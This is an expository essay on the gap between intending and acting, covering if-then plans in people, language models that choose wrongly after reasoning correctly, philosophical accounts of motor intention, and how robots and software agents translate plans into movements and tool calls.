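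Prudkov also makes more testable claims about language models. He says that because they generate one item after another, their models of the world are not hierarchical, meaning they lack stable parts against which to check changing ones. He concludes that they can't correct their own hallucinations, or false statements. He contrasts them with a chess program, whose goal of winning stays fixed while its moves change in response to its opponent.

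Paglieri and colleagues' agent is a counterexample to at least part of this. It is a single language model that generates one item after another, yet it writes a plan, keeps it while choosing many actions, and replaces it when circumstances change. According to a language model used to assess the plans, the agent completed 20 per cent of them and appropriately replaced 41 per cent, up from 16 and 35 per cent before reinforcement learning. Prudkov could reply that the hierarchy is in the written plan and not in the model. But when Paglieri and colleagues penalised planning more heavily, agents wrote fewer plans without doing much worse. They take this as a sign that the agents had begun to plan without writing anything down.

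Prudkov's claim about correction needs qualifying, because an agent that can run a program and read the error message can check its beliefs, and he says that every intelligent agent must update its model of the world through feedback. He may be right about a model that answers from memory and has nothing to check its answers against, but experiments on planning agents don't test that. His remark that AI systems mostly function in artificial environments is less accurate now, since the software repairs in Oota and colleagues' study came from real projects that nobody had simplified for a machine. However, the same study partly supports his view of intelligence, because agents that lose track of a ten-step plan don't yet have the stable upper level that he thinks intelligence requires.

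## Tying an intention to the moment of action

The clinic will text most of its patients, but the manager asks a receptionist to print reminder letters for those without a mobile phone. She agrees and intends to do it. Whether the letters go out depends on what she does on an afternoon with a queue at the desk.

### The gap between intending and doing

In *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, Sheeran and Webb (2016) report an average correlation of 0.53 between what people intend and what they later do, across 422 studies. This is a strong result by the standards of psychology, but intentions still account for only 28 per cent of the variation in what people do (the square of the correlation).

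A correlation can also make intentions look more powerful than they are. Someone who swims every Tuesday will probably say he intends to swim next Tuesday and will probably go, but he might have gone out of habit whatever he intended. To find out what intentions cause, researchers have to change them and see whether behaviour changes too. When experiments strengthened people's intentions by a medium-to-large amount, behaviour changed by only d = 0.36.

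The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. If both groups follow bell curves of the same width, d = 0.36 means that a random member of the group with stronger intentions will do more than a random member of the other group about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect.

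People can fail to do what they intended, or do something they didn't intend to do. Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they then acted, and found that the gap between intention and action comes mainly from "inclined abstainers", who intend to act but don't. Sheeran and Webb estimate that people carry out about half of their intentions.

Some inclined abstainers forget. In one experiment, 8 per cent of healthy young people forgot to carry out an intended action after a delay of five seconds, and 24 per cent forgot when they had to divide their attention. Others remember but miss the opportunity, especially if it is brief, or neglect something they needed to do beforehand. Some have second thoughts when it is time to act, because they didn't foresee how hungry or tired they would be.

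Feelings can also keep people from acting on their intentions. Sheeran and Webb cite a study in which patients who worried about a psychotherapy appointment were more likely to miss it, even though they strongly intended to go. Some of the clinic's 180 missed appointments may likewise come from patients who meant to attend.

Stability over time is the best sign that someone will carry out an intention, better than how certain they claim to be. Experience helps at first because it makes intentions more stable. With enough repetition, though, the behaviour becomes automatic and intentions predict it less well. This is a problem for the receptionist, who has saved thousands of bookings without printing a letter and can do it without thinking.

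### If-then plans

In the 1990s, Gollwitzer, who helped develop the Rubicon model of how thinking changes after a decision, proposed a remedy called an implementation intention. This is an if-then plan that links a cue the agent will notice to a response it can carry out at once. He distinguished it from a goal intention, such as "I intend to eat healthy food". Someone with that goal might plan, "If the waiter takes my order, then I will ask for a low-fat meal."

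According to the theory, such a plan should work because choosing the cue in advance makes it easier to notice, and linking it to a response makes the response start automatically. The person then doesn't have to decide again on the spot. Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe experiments on both effects in *Planning Promotes Goal Striving*.

In one experiment, participants heard different words in each ear and repeated aloud the words from one side. They repeated these less accurately when the words in the other ear described a cue from their own if-then plan, which suggests that the cue drew their attention even when they were trying to ignore it. People who had only a goal intention were disrupted less. In another study, people who had made if-then plans were quicker to recognise words describing the situation they had planned for, which partly explained why they were more successful in reaching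 their goals.

To test whether a planned response starts automatically, researchers asked people to press a button whenever a number appeared on a screen, while also doing a second task. Some people planned to respond especially fast to the number 3. They did so whether the second task was easy or hard, so the planned response seemed to need little attention. In other experiments, the cue appeared too briefly for people to notice it consciously. It still sped up responses in people who had an if-then plan, but not in people who had only a goal.

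A plan for one cue can make people worse at responding to other cues. In another experiment, participants listened for five-letter words in a story read aloud quickly. Those who had made if-then plans for "Laura" and "mouse" caught these two words more often, but responded less well to the other five-letter words. A receptionist watching for blank phone numbers may therefore be slower to spot a wrong address.

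If-then plans do not seem to work by making people more determined. In one study, hospital patients going through opiate withdrawal had until the end of the day to write a short CV. Half planned when and where they would start and what they would write first, while the others made a similar plan about lunch. The two groups reported the same commitment to writing the CV, but 80 per cent of those who had planned it finished it, compared with none of the others. Across 66 studies that measured commitment or confidence after people made if-then plans, the plans had almost no effect on either.

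Gollwitzer and his collaborators ran many of these experiments, so independent tests matter. The CV was also a favourable case for if-then plans because it was a single task due the same day.

### A plan for the receptionist

Researchers have used the label "implementation intention" for many kinds of planning. Melum and Martiny-Huenger (2026), in *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans*, require a cue the person can perceive, a response she can carry out directly, and a clear link between them. By this standard, "go for a run on Thursday at 6pm" doesn't qualify, because there may be nothing to perceive at 6pm and she may have to do something else before she can run, such as find her shoes.

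The receptionist could make her intention more specific in several ways, most of which fall short.

| Plan | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| "I'll remember the patients without mobiles." | Nothing prompts her to act. |
| "I'll do the letters on Thursday at four." | She may be on the phone at four and not look at the clock. |
| "If a patient seems likely to forget, then I'll print a letter." | She has to make a judgement about each patient, so the cue is easy to miss. |
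| "If the mobile-number box is blank, then I'll make sure the patient gets a reminder." | She notices the cue but still has to work out what to do. |
| "If the mobile-number box is blank when I save a booking, then I'll print the letter before I take another call." | Nothing, as long as the printer works and the letter is ready to print. |

The last plan depends on having the letters ready and within reach. If she has to write each one from scratch, or walk to another floor to collect it, she will again be relying on memory and goodwill. The manager can help by putting a print button next to the box.

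### How much if-then plans help

A 2006 review of 94 tests with more than 8,000 participants found that if-then plans had an average effect of d = 0.65 on reaching goals, beyond the effect of having the goal. If results with and without a plan follow bell curves of equal spread, a randomly chosen person with an if-then plan would do better than a randomly chosen person without one about 68 per cent of the time. A 2024 review of 642 tests found effects from d = 0.27 to d = 0.66 on thoughts, feelings and behaviour. The effects were larger when the plans had an if-then format, when people were highly motivated and when they rehearsed the plan.

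The 2024 average was 0.43 for the 373 tests classed as if-then planning, but Melum and Martiny-Huenger question how the reviewers chose these tests. The reviewers needed to know what the plans contained, which favours laboratory studies in which the experimenter supplies the plan. In everyday trials people usually write their own plans, and the published articles rarely list them. The average may therefore describe researchers' well-written plans better than the plans people write for themselves.

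Publication bias can also inflate an average, because a review of published work will overestimate an effect if the studies that didn't find it go unpublished. Three reviews of planning and healthy eating found effects of 0.51, 0.33 and 0.26, and correcting for publication bias reduced the last to 0.12. At 0.12, a planner would do better than a non-planner only 53 per cent of the time. These reviews included looser kinds of planning, though, so weak plans may partly explain the small effect.

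To separate the two explanations, Melum and Martiny-Huenger included only trials that used strict if-then plans and also encouraged the comparison group to eat better. They found 12 comparisons, with 2,399 adults. People who made if-then plans reported eating 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day (95 per cent confidence interval 0.11 to 0.48). This figure is in portions, so it can't be compared directly with the values of d. A portion is about 80 grams, so the average gain was about 23 grams a day.

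Even that may be too high, because every trial relied on what people said they had eaten. Someone who has just written "If it is lunchtime, then I will eat an apple" may remember her apples better, or be more reluctant to admit to eating crisps. But making the plan takes only a few minutes, so a small benefit could still be worthwhile.

Children get a similar benefit. Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026), in *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, combined 52 effects from 42 studies with nearly 13,000 children and found an average of g = 0.31 (g is d corrected for small samples). They estimated that about two-thirds of the variation between results reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to the effect of any one programme. The effects were stronger in younger children and, in some analyses, in children with attention-deficit/hyperactivity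 disorder. This fits the idea that the plans partly replace the need for self-control.

A large field experiment gives reason for more doubt. In *The limits of simple implementation intentions*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2018) asked half of 877 gym members to tick the days and hours when they would exercise over the next two weeks, and offered to send calendar invitations for those times. The others ticked the times when they had exercised in the previous two weeks. According to check-in records, the planners then visited 2.3 times on average and the others 2.6 times. The confidence interval ruled out an increase in visits of more than 2 per cent from planning.

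The gym members took the planning seriously, and someone who planned to go on a particular day was 21 percentage points more likely to go that day. But planning didn't increase the number of visits. People mostly planned to go on days when they would have gone anyway. If the researchers had measured only the correlation between plans and visits, they might have concluded that planning increased visits.

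Carrera and colleagues suggest several reasons why plans might do less for repeated activities than for single acts, such as getting a vaccination. People may already have a routine, and a planned visit may replace an unplanned one. A cue may also matter less when people have another chance tomorrow. An earlier experiment on flu vaccination found that prompting people to plan helped at sites that offered the vaccine on only one day, but not at sites that offered it on several days.

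Defenders of the theory can reply that ticking a box for Thursday at six isn't an if-then plan, since it specifies neither a perceivable cue nor a direct response. Psychologists had already distinguished the two kinds of planning in 2014, so this reply isn't just an excuse made up after the result. But the reply narrows the theory's claim considerably. Employers and health services often use prompts like the one at the gym because they are cheap, and the good results for carefully written if-then plans don't show that these prompts work.

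The receptionist's case has some of the features that favour an if-then plan. The cue is specific, the response takes a few seconds, and she has nothing against printing letters. However, she has to do it many times a week, and the evidence for if-then plans is weaker for repeated behaviour. The manager could count the letters for a month to see whether the plan is working.

### Models that work out the right choice and take another

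Language models can also fail to act on what they have worked out, which researchers call the knowing-doing gap. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the case where a model can write a correct solution, or even a correct algorithm, but can't carry it out correctly.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap with a bandit problem, named after the one-armed bandits in casinos. The model faces a row of buttons that pay different average rewards, and has 50 presses in which to earn as much as it can. It has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that might be better. A standard algorithm does this by giving each button *a* a score, which in a common version is

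score(*a*) = average reward from *a* + √(2 ln *t* / *n*(*a*)),

where *t* is the total number of presses so far and *n*(*a*) is the number of times the player has pressed *a*. Suppose that after 20 presses the red button has paid 0.5 on average over ten presses, and the blue button 0.3 over two. Red scores about 1.27 and blue about 2.03, so the algorithm presses blue, because it knows less about it. A button that nobody has pressed has an unlimited score, so the algorithm tries every button at least once.

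Schmied and colleagues had Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model from Google, write out this algorithm, calculate the scores and then choose. It identified the right button in 87 per cent of its written calculations. But even when the calculation was right, it took the best action only 21 per cent of the time and the "greedy" action 58 per cent (64 per cent in the paper's introduction). The greedy action is the button with the highest score among those already tried, so it differs from the best action only when the best button is a new one. In these cases, the model had worked out that it should try a new button but pressed one it had already tried.

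This failure is narrower than the phrase "knowing-doing gap" suggests. When the researchers added a rule that made the agent try every button at the start, the same model performed nearly as well as the algorithm. It could act on what it knew about familiar buttons, but it mainly had trouble exploring. The rule works somewhat like an if-then plan in which an untried button is the cue and pressing it is the response, except that the researchers enforced it.

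Schmied and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning on the models' own reasoning narrowed the gap. Their main results show that trained models tried more buttons and lost less reward, but these results don't directly measure the gap, and in the bandit experiments they trained only the two smaller versions of Gemma 2. *PaperGuide* (2026) measures it more directly, comparing a small model trained to read research papers efficiently with the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. When the reasoning was correct, the trained model chose the right button 50.3 per cent of the time and Qwen 41.6 per cent. This is weak evidence of improvement, because guessing among three buttons would be right a third of the time and both models reasoned correctly in fewer than one case in five.

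### Results from newer models

All of these models are old or small, so the gap might have closed as models improved. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026) tested 17 fast systems and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which reasons before answering. Most of the fast systems choose an agent's next action from a list in a single pass, without writing anything. For each of 19,663 situations, such as a search for an object in a simulated house, the researchers asked separately for the best next action and for facts about the situation, such as whether the last action had succeeded.

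GPT-6.1 Sol chose a correct action in 88.4 per cent of situations. In 85 per cent of its errors, it had answered every factual question correctly. Across the six most accurate systems, this share ranged from 73 to 85 per cent. Li and colleagues conclude that better systems mainly misread less, but still choose wrongly after reading correctly.

That conclusion needs care, because a system that reads well will make most of its errors after reading correctly, however good it is at choosing. GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94.3 per cent of situations, so about 94 per cent of its errors would occur in those situations if facts had no bearing on its choices. The actual share is lower because it chose wrongly in only 10.5 per cent of those situations, compared with about 30 per cent of the situations where it got a fact wrong. The 10.5 per cent is therefore a better measure of the gap. The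 equivalent figure for JEV, one of the stronger fast systems, is about 21 per cent.

The factual questions may also have left out something the model needed to know, so Li and colleagues generated situations in which the facts they asked about were enough to determine the right action. Some models read every fact correctly and chose perfectly when given only the facts. But their accuracy fell by 20 to 45 percentage points when they had to find the facts in the agent's full history and choose the action. A short program that worked out the action from the models' own factual answers was right 96 to 100 per cent of the time, so the models had the information they needed but failed to put it together.

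In the simulated house, giving JEV its next subgoal improved its accuracy by 16 points, while no set of extra facts added more than 5. A subgoal such as "find a clean cup" is closer to an action than a list of facts is. An if-then plan also helps by settling what to do, but it does so in advance.

### Does reasoning first help?

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, as it moved through a grid to fetch a key and unlock a door. They estimated where the model believed it was from its internal activity, and inferred how much it valued each position from its moves. The belief-action gap is the value of the best move, given those beliefs, minus the value of the move the model made. The gap fell from 0.467 when the model had to answer immediately to 0.268 after it had reasoned.

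The comparison depends on how well the researchers inferred the model's values. The inferred values predicted only 29.2 per cent of its moves in new situations before it reasoned and 45.2 per cent afterwards, compared with 25 per cent for guessing among four directions. Part of the apparent gap before reasoning may therefore come from poor estimates of what the model valued. Clearer evidence comes from three cases in which the model correctly reported a wall in the direction it had chosen and moved that way anyway.

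Okcu and colleagues also tracked the choice as it formed, by interrupting the reasoning and forcing an answer. The model's preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. When the model stated a decision in the text, its preference had nearly always settled already, usually some time before. The text still influenced the choice. When the researchers added a sentence favouring the second most likely move, the model usually switched to it, though less often if it had been nearly certain.

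Reasoning before acting doesn't always make a model's actions match its stated values more closely. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, asked four models which values, such as security or achievement, they should encourage when advising someone with a dilemma. The models then gave their advice, either at once or after writing out their reasoning. After reasoning, the advice matched the stated values less well for GPT-4o and two small open models, but slightly better for Gemini-3-Flash.

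The "action" in this study is a piece of text. The study also counted a value as neutral if the advice never mentioned it. A model that favoured achievement in general but didn't bring it up with a grieving user would therefore score as inconsistent, although leaving it out might be good judgement. Rakshit and colleagues found that checking and rewriting the final advice improved consistency more than correcting the reasoning did. To make a model's conduct fit a standard, it seems safer to check the conduct than to rely on the reasoning that came before it.

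### How far the comparison with people holds

Both gaps involve a good statement and a poor action, but the experiments on models mostly measure failures to act on a judgment about what is best, rather than failures to carry out an intention. When Gemma 2 calculates that the blue button has the highest score, it has concluded that pressing it would be best, but it may never have formed an intention to do so. It is more like a smoker who knows she ought to quit but hasn't resolved to. The agents that wrote plans and departed from them, in the experiments by Oota and colleagues, are a closer match for Sheeran's inclined abstainers.

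The causes also differ. People forget their intentions overnight or don't notice the chance to act on them. In these experiments, the model's calculation was usually still in the text it was working from, and the researchers asked it to act at the right moment. Agents can also lose track of their goals during long tasks, but that didn't cause these failures. The closest human parallel is having second thoughts, since the grid-world model often changed its preferred move before settling on one, sometimes from a good move to a bad one. Even so, Okcu and colleagues warn that their terms, including "belief" and "commitment", describe measurements and aren't evidence of human-like intentions.

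An if-then plan helps people notice a cue and respond without further thought, but it may not help a model in the same way. None of these experiments tests whether writing such a plan into a model's instructions would help. A model that reads a changed rule correctly may still not follow it. In Li and colleagues' tests, the systems acted on such changes in only 22 to 72 per cent of cases.

The more promising approach is to have software, rather than the model, carry out the last step. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests having the model write an algorithm for an ordinary program to run. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that a short program could choose correctly using the models' own answers. It also fits Oota and colleagues' finding that agents did better when software made them follow the structure of their plans.

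At the clinic, the agent could write a rule that makes the booking system print the letter whenever someone saves a booking with no mobile number. The system would do this every time, without calling the model again. But it would also print a letter for a patient who had asked the clinic not to write to her at home, a request that a receptionist who knew her might have remembered. The agent has to anticipate such cases when it writes the rule, and make the system check the patient's contact preferences before printing.

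## Turning an intention into movements and commands

The clinic's booking system can print a reminder letter, but the receptionist still has to pick it up and put it in the post tray. Her intention doesn't specify the angle of her wrist or the force of her fingers, and she couldn't describe either. Something has to settle these details to suit her intention.

### From decision to muscle

Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, divides this work among three levels of intention. Suppose the receptionist decides in the morning to get the day's letters into the five o'clock post. This is a distal intention, close to Bratman's intentions for the future. She can form it long before she acts, so it describes the action only in general terms. At ten to five she sees the letters on the printer and decides to pick them up now. This proximal intention applies her plan to the things in front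 of her. As she reaches, a motor intention guides her arm and hand. At this level, her brain represents the letters' location as the movements needed to reach them, and their size and shape as the grip they require. The grip also depends on what she will do next, just as people grasp a cup differently when they mean to drink from it than when they mean to turn it upside down.

Earlier theories with two kinds of intention tended to assume that the first had no further role once the second took over. Pacherie thinks the three kinds in her theory all stay active and correct different mistakes. If the receptionist notices that a patient's diagnosis shows through an envelope window, her distal intention gives her a reason to stop, because she wanted to help patients and not embarrass them. If the post tray is full, she adjusts at the proximal level and uses the one beside it. If the letters are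 heavier than they looked, her grip tightens before she has thought about it. Some acts skip levels. She may start tidying her desk out of habit, notice what she is doing, and only then form a proximal intention to carry on.

The levels also work at different speeds. Pacherie describes experiments in which people pointed at a target that sometimes jumped after they had started moving. They hit it in its new position without noticing the jump or their own correction. In a later version, the experimenters told people to follow the target if it jumped but to stop if it changed colour. When the target did both, people who corrected their movement within about 200 to 290 milliseconds pointed at the new position instead of stopping.

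Philosophers disagree about whether motor intentions count as intentions. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, objects that some of them break the rules that intentions should meet. People often have no conscious access to them and can't check them against their other plans, so they can't make them strongly consistent in Bratman's sense. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, reply that motor intentions meet this requirement indirectly, because higher levels limit which ones form and errors become apparent during the action. This is reasonable for most actions, but the supervision can come too late, as in the pointing experiment, where people's hands briefly moved toward a target that they had agreed to leave alone.

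Motor intentions may also help explain what makes something an action. In a case that Mylopoulos and Pacherie borrow, John intends to kneel and propose marriage, but the sight of his beloved so overcomes him that his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused the movement, yet he didn't kneel intentionally. On their view, he lacked a motor intention to guide his descent. *Is motor representation a potential answer to the problem of causal deviance?* points out that this kind of answer needs an account of how an intention gives rise to a motor representation.

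### The interface problem

Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014), in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*, named this difficulty the interface problem. They imagine someone strapped to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge her into freezing water. She decides that pulling a lever is her best chance. Her intention, "I will pull that lever", has sentence-like content that she can use in reasoning. The motor representations that guide her arm also specify outcomes, such as grasping the lever, but they aren't like sentences. The problem is to explain what makes the two match, since it can't be luck that both concern the same lever.

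The problem depends on a difference in format. In Butterfill and Sinigaglia's example, a line on a map and a list of written instructions can give the same route to a railway station in different formats. To show that motor representations have their own format, they compare tasks in which people judge whether a rotated picture shows a left or right hand, or whether a rotated letter is the right way round. Most people are less accurate with hands in positions that would be awkward to adopt, but have no such trouble with letters. People with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease that impairs motor representation, show no such difference between hands and letters. Everyone saw the same pictures, so Butterfill and Sinigaglia think the two groups were probably not representing different things. A better explanation is that most people use a motor format for the hands.

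Intentions, by contrast, can have contents that no movement could express. For example, someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without having decided which ones.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia reject two simple explanations of how the intention and the motor representation come to match. The first is that the sight of the lever triggers both, but people often form intentions about things they can't see. The second is that the brain translates the intention into a motor format, which they reject because nobody knew anything about how such a translation would work. This objection is weaker than the first, since it is as much a reason to investigate translation as to avoid it.

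### Answers to the interface problem

Butterfill and Sinigaglia's own answer is that an intention can take its content from a motor representation. Someone who points to a line on a map and says "Follow this route" gives an instruction about the route without describing it in words. A surgeon might likewise imagine several ways of gripping a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works and think "Do that". Her thought refers to the grip through the motor representation involved in imagining it. People need some experience of acting to acquire concepts that refer in this way, but they can use them afterwards without imagining the action again.

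Mylopoulos and Pacherie object that the surgeon has to pick out the right motor representation to defer to, just as a traveller has to point to the right line, and that this seems to require the translation that Butterfill and Sinigaglia wanted to avoid. Evidence that people can reliably perform basic movements they have never made or imagined would also count against the theory, because they would have no motor representation to defer to.

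Mylopoulos and Pacherie instead propose that people learn the link between intentions and movements. A fan of figure skating may know what a triple salchow looks like, but only someone who can perform the jump has what they call an executable concept of it. Practice connects this concept to a motor schema, a stable outline of the movement that leaves some values open, such as the distance to the target and the angle of the elbow in a schema for reaching. Forming a proximal intention activates the schema, and attention to the target helps fill in the values. The intention therefore narrows the range of possible movements but doesn't determine the exact one.

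In *The skill of translating thought into action*, Christensen (2020) argues that learned associations can't be the whole answer, because they connect only items that a person already has, whereas skilled people fluently produce actions they have never performed before. Open values meet part of this objection, since one schema can produce countless different reaches. Suppose, though, that the receptionist intends to pick up a letter gently because the ink is wet. She can see the letter's position and size, but she takes extra care because of what she knows about ink, and something has to turn that knowledge into a lighter grip. People do seem able to vary their movements in ways that perception doesn't specify, which counts against the schema theory. Mylopoulos and Pacherie themselves describe an experiment with matchboxes of the same size, some of them genuine boxes from a small brand and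 others shrunken replicas of a larger brand's box. People opened their hands wider for the replicas.

Shepherd (2017), in *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention*, similarly objects that the link between the concept and the schema is what needed explaining. He suggests that some proximal intentions have both formats, so they can take part in reasoning and communicate with the motor system. His evidence comes from experiments in which people moved a hidden hand to steer a cursor to a target, while the experimenters rotated the cursor's path by 45 degrees. When the experimenters explained the rotation, people aimed to one side and hit the target at once, but over the following attempts their movements drifted away from it. The motor system was still correcting the mismatch between where people aimed and where the cursor went, even though they were succeeding. In a longer experiment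 of 320 attempts, people learned to adjust their aim to cancel the drift and had almost eliminated their errors by the end.

Shepherd takes these results to show that an intention can set the point around which the motor system learns. The results also pose a problem for the deferral theory, because people overrode the motor process rather than deferring to it. But Mylopoulos and Pacherie reply that two states in different formats could produce the same results if they were closely coordinated. Shepherd accepts that practice can create such coordination for familiar actions, like grasping your own coffee mug. If practice can also create it for unfamiliar actions, intentions don't need a second format.

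Christensen questions how the problem is framed, arguing that researchers on motor control have commonly assumed that translation happens and that the boundary between thinking and moving is less sharp than the problem suggests. DF, a patient with damage to a brain area involved in recognising objects, could grasp objects normally but had trouble choosing the useful part, such as a handle. In another study, people who memorised letters while opening drawers and turning over cups remembered them less well, which suggests that planning the movements drew on the same limited resource as conscious thought. On this view, translation has to produce something appropriate at the next level down, as when "send the letters" leads to a reach, but it need not preserve meaning exactly.

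The most recent answer, *The do-able solution to the interface problem* (2025), denies that intentions are like sentences and argues that the best reason for denying this also explains the problem away. This would remove the puzzle about how a sentence-like state can match a motor one. It would still leave the practical question of how an intention such as "send the letters" becomes specific movements, since it is far less detailed than any movement, whatever its format. *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning* makes the related point that hierarchical models such as Mylopoulos and Pacherie's have to explain how people interpret abstract goals in terms of a particular situation.

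Christensen's approach seems the most promising because it treats translation as something to study rather than rule out. It would lose support if people turned out to find suitable movements for new intentions only by trial and error.

### Feedback loops that set each other's targets

An older tradition describes behaviour using a hierarchy of feedback loops instead of sentences. William Powers set out this theory in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). Each loop compares what the agent perceives with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference, as a thermostat does. A higher loop acts by changing the reference value of the loop below. For example, when a driver sees that her car is 40 centimetres left of where she wants it, one loop sets a new target for the steering wheel's angle. A lower loop compares the wheel's angle with that target and sets targets for her arms, and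 loops below that control the tension in her muscles. If a crosswind pushes the car, her arms compensate without a new decision.

This arrangement explains how an agent can achieve the same result with different movements. It also provides a way to test what an agent is controlling. If someone disturbs a quantity and the agent keeps cancelling the disturbance, the agent is probably controlling that quantity or something closely related to it.

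Feedback alone would be too slow for fast movements, because nerves take time to carry signals. In the models that Pacherie describes, the motor system therefore also predicts the result of each command. It can compare this prediction with the goal and correct errors before sensory feedback arrives. It then compares the actual result with the prediction to improve later predictions, and with the goal to improve later commands.

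Charles Carver and Michael Scheier extended Powers's hierarchy to personality and social behaviour. Their hierarchy runs from ideals about what kind of person to be, down to principles such as being considerate, then programmes of action such as clearing snow from a neighbour's path, and finally movements. A considerate person who sees the snow notices a gap between her principle and her conduct, and adopts the programme of clearing the path to reduce it.

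The interface problem has a clear answer in the lower part of this hierarchy, where one loop passes another a quantity such as an angle. It has no such answer in the upper part, because "be considerate" has no number attached and somebody still has to specify what it requires. Calling the gap an error doesn't explain how the person chose clearing snow over making a friendly phone call. The theory is most convincing where researchers can measure the quantity and disturb it.

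### Attention to detail when an act gets hard

People can describe what they are doing at several levels. The cook, for example, could call chopping nuts "making a salad". Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner's action identification theory, which they set out fully in 1987, predicts which description will guide the act. In the theory, people use one main description to keep an act going. When they have a choice, they tend to move to a higher-level description, which gives the act's purpose or effects. If they can't carry out the act under that description, they move to a lower-level one, which gives its details.

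In a 1984 experiment, Wegner, Vallacher and colleagues had people drink coffee from either an ordinary cup or a heavy, unwieldy one. Those with the unwieldy cup were more likely to describe the details of what they were doing, such as lifting a cup to their lips. They were also more open to a new explanation of why they were doing it. When the researchers suggested that drinking coffee was a way of seeking or avoiding stimulation, these people tended to turn music up or down accordingly.

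In the cup experiment, people paid more attention to detail when the act became difficult, but difficulty may not explain all of the effect because a heavy object also draws attention to itself. A later experiment on public speaking varied difficulty without changing any equipment. People spoke to an audience they believed would be easy or hard to persuade, and the researchers directed the speakers' attention to either the purpose of the speech or its delivery. Speakers made fewer speech errors when they thought about purpose with the easy audience and about delivery with the hard one.

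Too much attention to detail can spoil a skill. Shepherd describes a study of typists who averaged 68 words a minute. When the researchers asked them to type only the letters that one hand would normally type, the typists became much slower and less accurate. They didn't know which hand typed which letter, though they had typed that way for years. Typists can therefore shift their attention from composing a letter to pressing keys, but they can't access much of what happens below that level.

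### A robot that multiplies usefulness by feasibility

Robots make the interface problem concrete. A language model can suggest that a robot clean up a spill by fetching a sponge, but the robot's motors need angles and forces, and the model may not know whether there is a sponge nearby. In 2022, researchers at Google built a system called SayCan to deal with this. They gave a robot a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "pick up the sponge". At each step, a language model scored how likely each description was as the next thing to do, and a second model, trained on the robot's experience, estimated the chance that the skill would succeed from where the robot was. The robot chose the skill with the highest product,

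score = usefulness × chance of success.

Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the robot can't see the sponge. "Pick up the sponge" might score 0.6 for usefulness but only 0.2 for success, which multiply to 0.12. "Find a sponge" might score 0.3 and 0.9, which multiply to 0.27. The robot therefore looks for a sponge first, then scores the skills again from its new position.

Given 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of steps for 84 per cent and completed 74 per cent. When the researchers removed its estimates of whether the robot could carry out each step, it chose a suitable sequence for only 67 per cent.

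A weakness of the product is that it scores only one step at a time. If the only sponge is hard to grasp, an easier but less helpful step can keep scoring higher, even though no sequence without the sponge will clean the floor. SayCan also relied on a fixed list that paired phrases with skills. The list resembles Mylopoulos and Pacherie's learned links without their open values, and Christensen's objection applies to it directly. A robot with a skill for picking up a sponge can't pick it up more gently unless somebody has trained a skill for that.

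### Robots that learn the translation

Newer robots use vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and words and produce motor commands directly. Engineers have trained these models on many examples of instructions paired with movements, so the models learn the translation that Butterfill and Sinigaglia set aside. This shows that such a translation is possible, but not that people do it the same way.

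Many of these systems still separate planning from movement. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, pairs two models. The planner reasons about the task, can look things up online, and gives instructions in ordinary language. For example, it can find the local recycling rules and tell the robot which bin each object belongs in. The second model turns each instruction into movements and can write out short intermediate steps before it acts. Google DeepMind reported that long tasks went better with this planner than with a general-purpose Gemini model in its place, which suggests that planning for a robot requires some knowledge of bodies and objects.

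The company Physical Intelligence put both levels into one model, pi-0.5, in April 2025. The model first writes a subtask, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces one second of movement in 50 small steps. The company tested it by having robots tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. After training in about 100 places, it did nearly as well as a version trained in the test homes.

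Physical Intelligence also tried other ways of choosing the subtasks. The robot did best when it chose its own, better even than when a person chose them. A version that had learned about subtasks in training but didn't write them out while working came second. The robot did worst when GPT-4 chose the subtasks without special training. The plan on its own therefore mattered less than training the two levels together, so that the model's instructions suited the movements it could make. We would expect this if, as Christensen thinks, skill learning shapes the connection between thought and movement.

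Both lines of work continued in 2026. Google DeepMind's newer planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, read industrial gauges correctly in 86 per cent of the company's tests, compared with 23 per cent for its predecessor. Those tests measured how well the planner sees and reasons, not how well a robot moves. Physical Intelligence's pi-0.7 can take a written subtask together with a generated picture of how the scene should soon look. A picture can show where a sleeve should lie more exactly than a sentence can, so it serves as an intermediate step between words and movements. The company reported that the model folded laundry on a type of robot it had never seen used for folding, about as successfully as experienced human operators trying the task on that robot for the first time.

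Helix 02, which the robot maker Figure announced in January 2026, comes closest to Pacherie's three levels. Its slowest part interprets the scene and the instruction, a faster one sets joint targets 200 times a second, and the fastest controls balance and contact 1,000 times a second. Figure showed a robot using it to unload and reload a dishwasher for four minutes without help. One demonstration is not enough to tell how often the robot would succeed. The companies also ran all of these tests themselves, on tasks they chose.

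### Agents that act only through software

The clinic's language-model agent has no arms, but it also has to turn its intentions into actions. Suppose it intends to remind Mrs Khan about her appointment on Thursday. It writes a tool call, a structured request containing her patient number, the message and the time to send it. A program checks that the request has the right form and passes it to the supplier, whose software routes the text through the phone network. If some of the data is lost on the way, networking software resends it without notifying the agent, much as a person's hand follows a target that the person hasn't noticed moving.

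The ordinary programs that carry out the tool call therefore serve as the motor level. Writing the call resembles forming a proximal intention, since it applies a general plan to a particular patient and time. An agent that operates a computer through its screen has a harder job, because it must turn "press Save" into the position of a button that may have moved since the agent last checked the screen.

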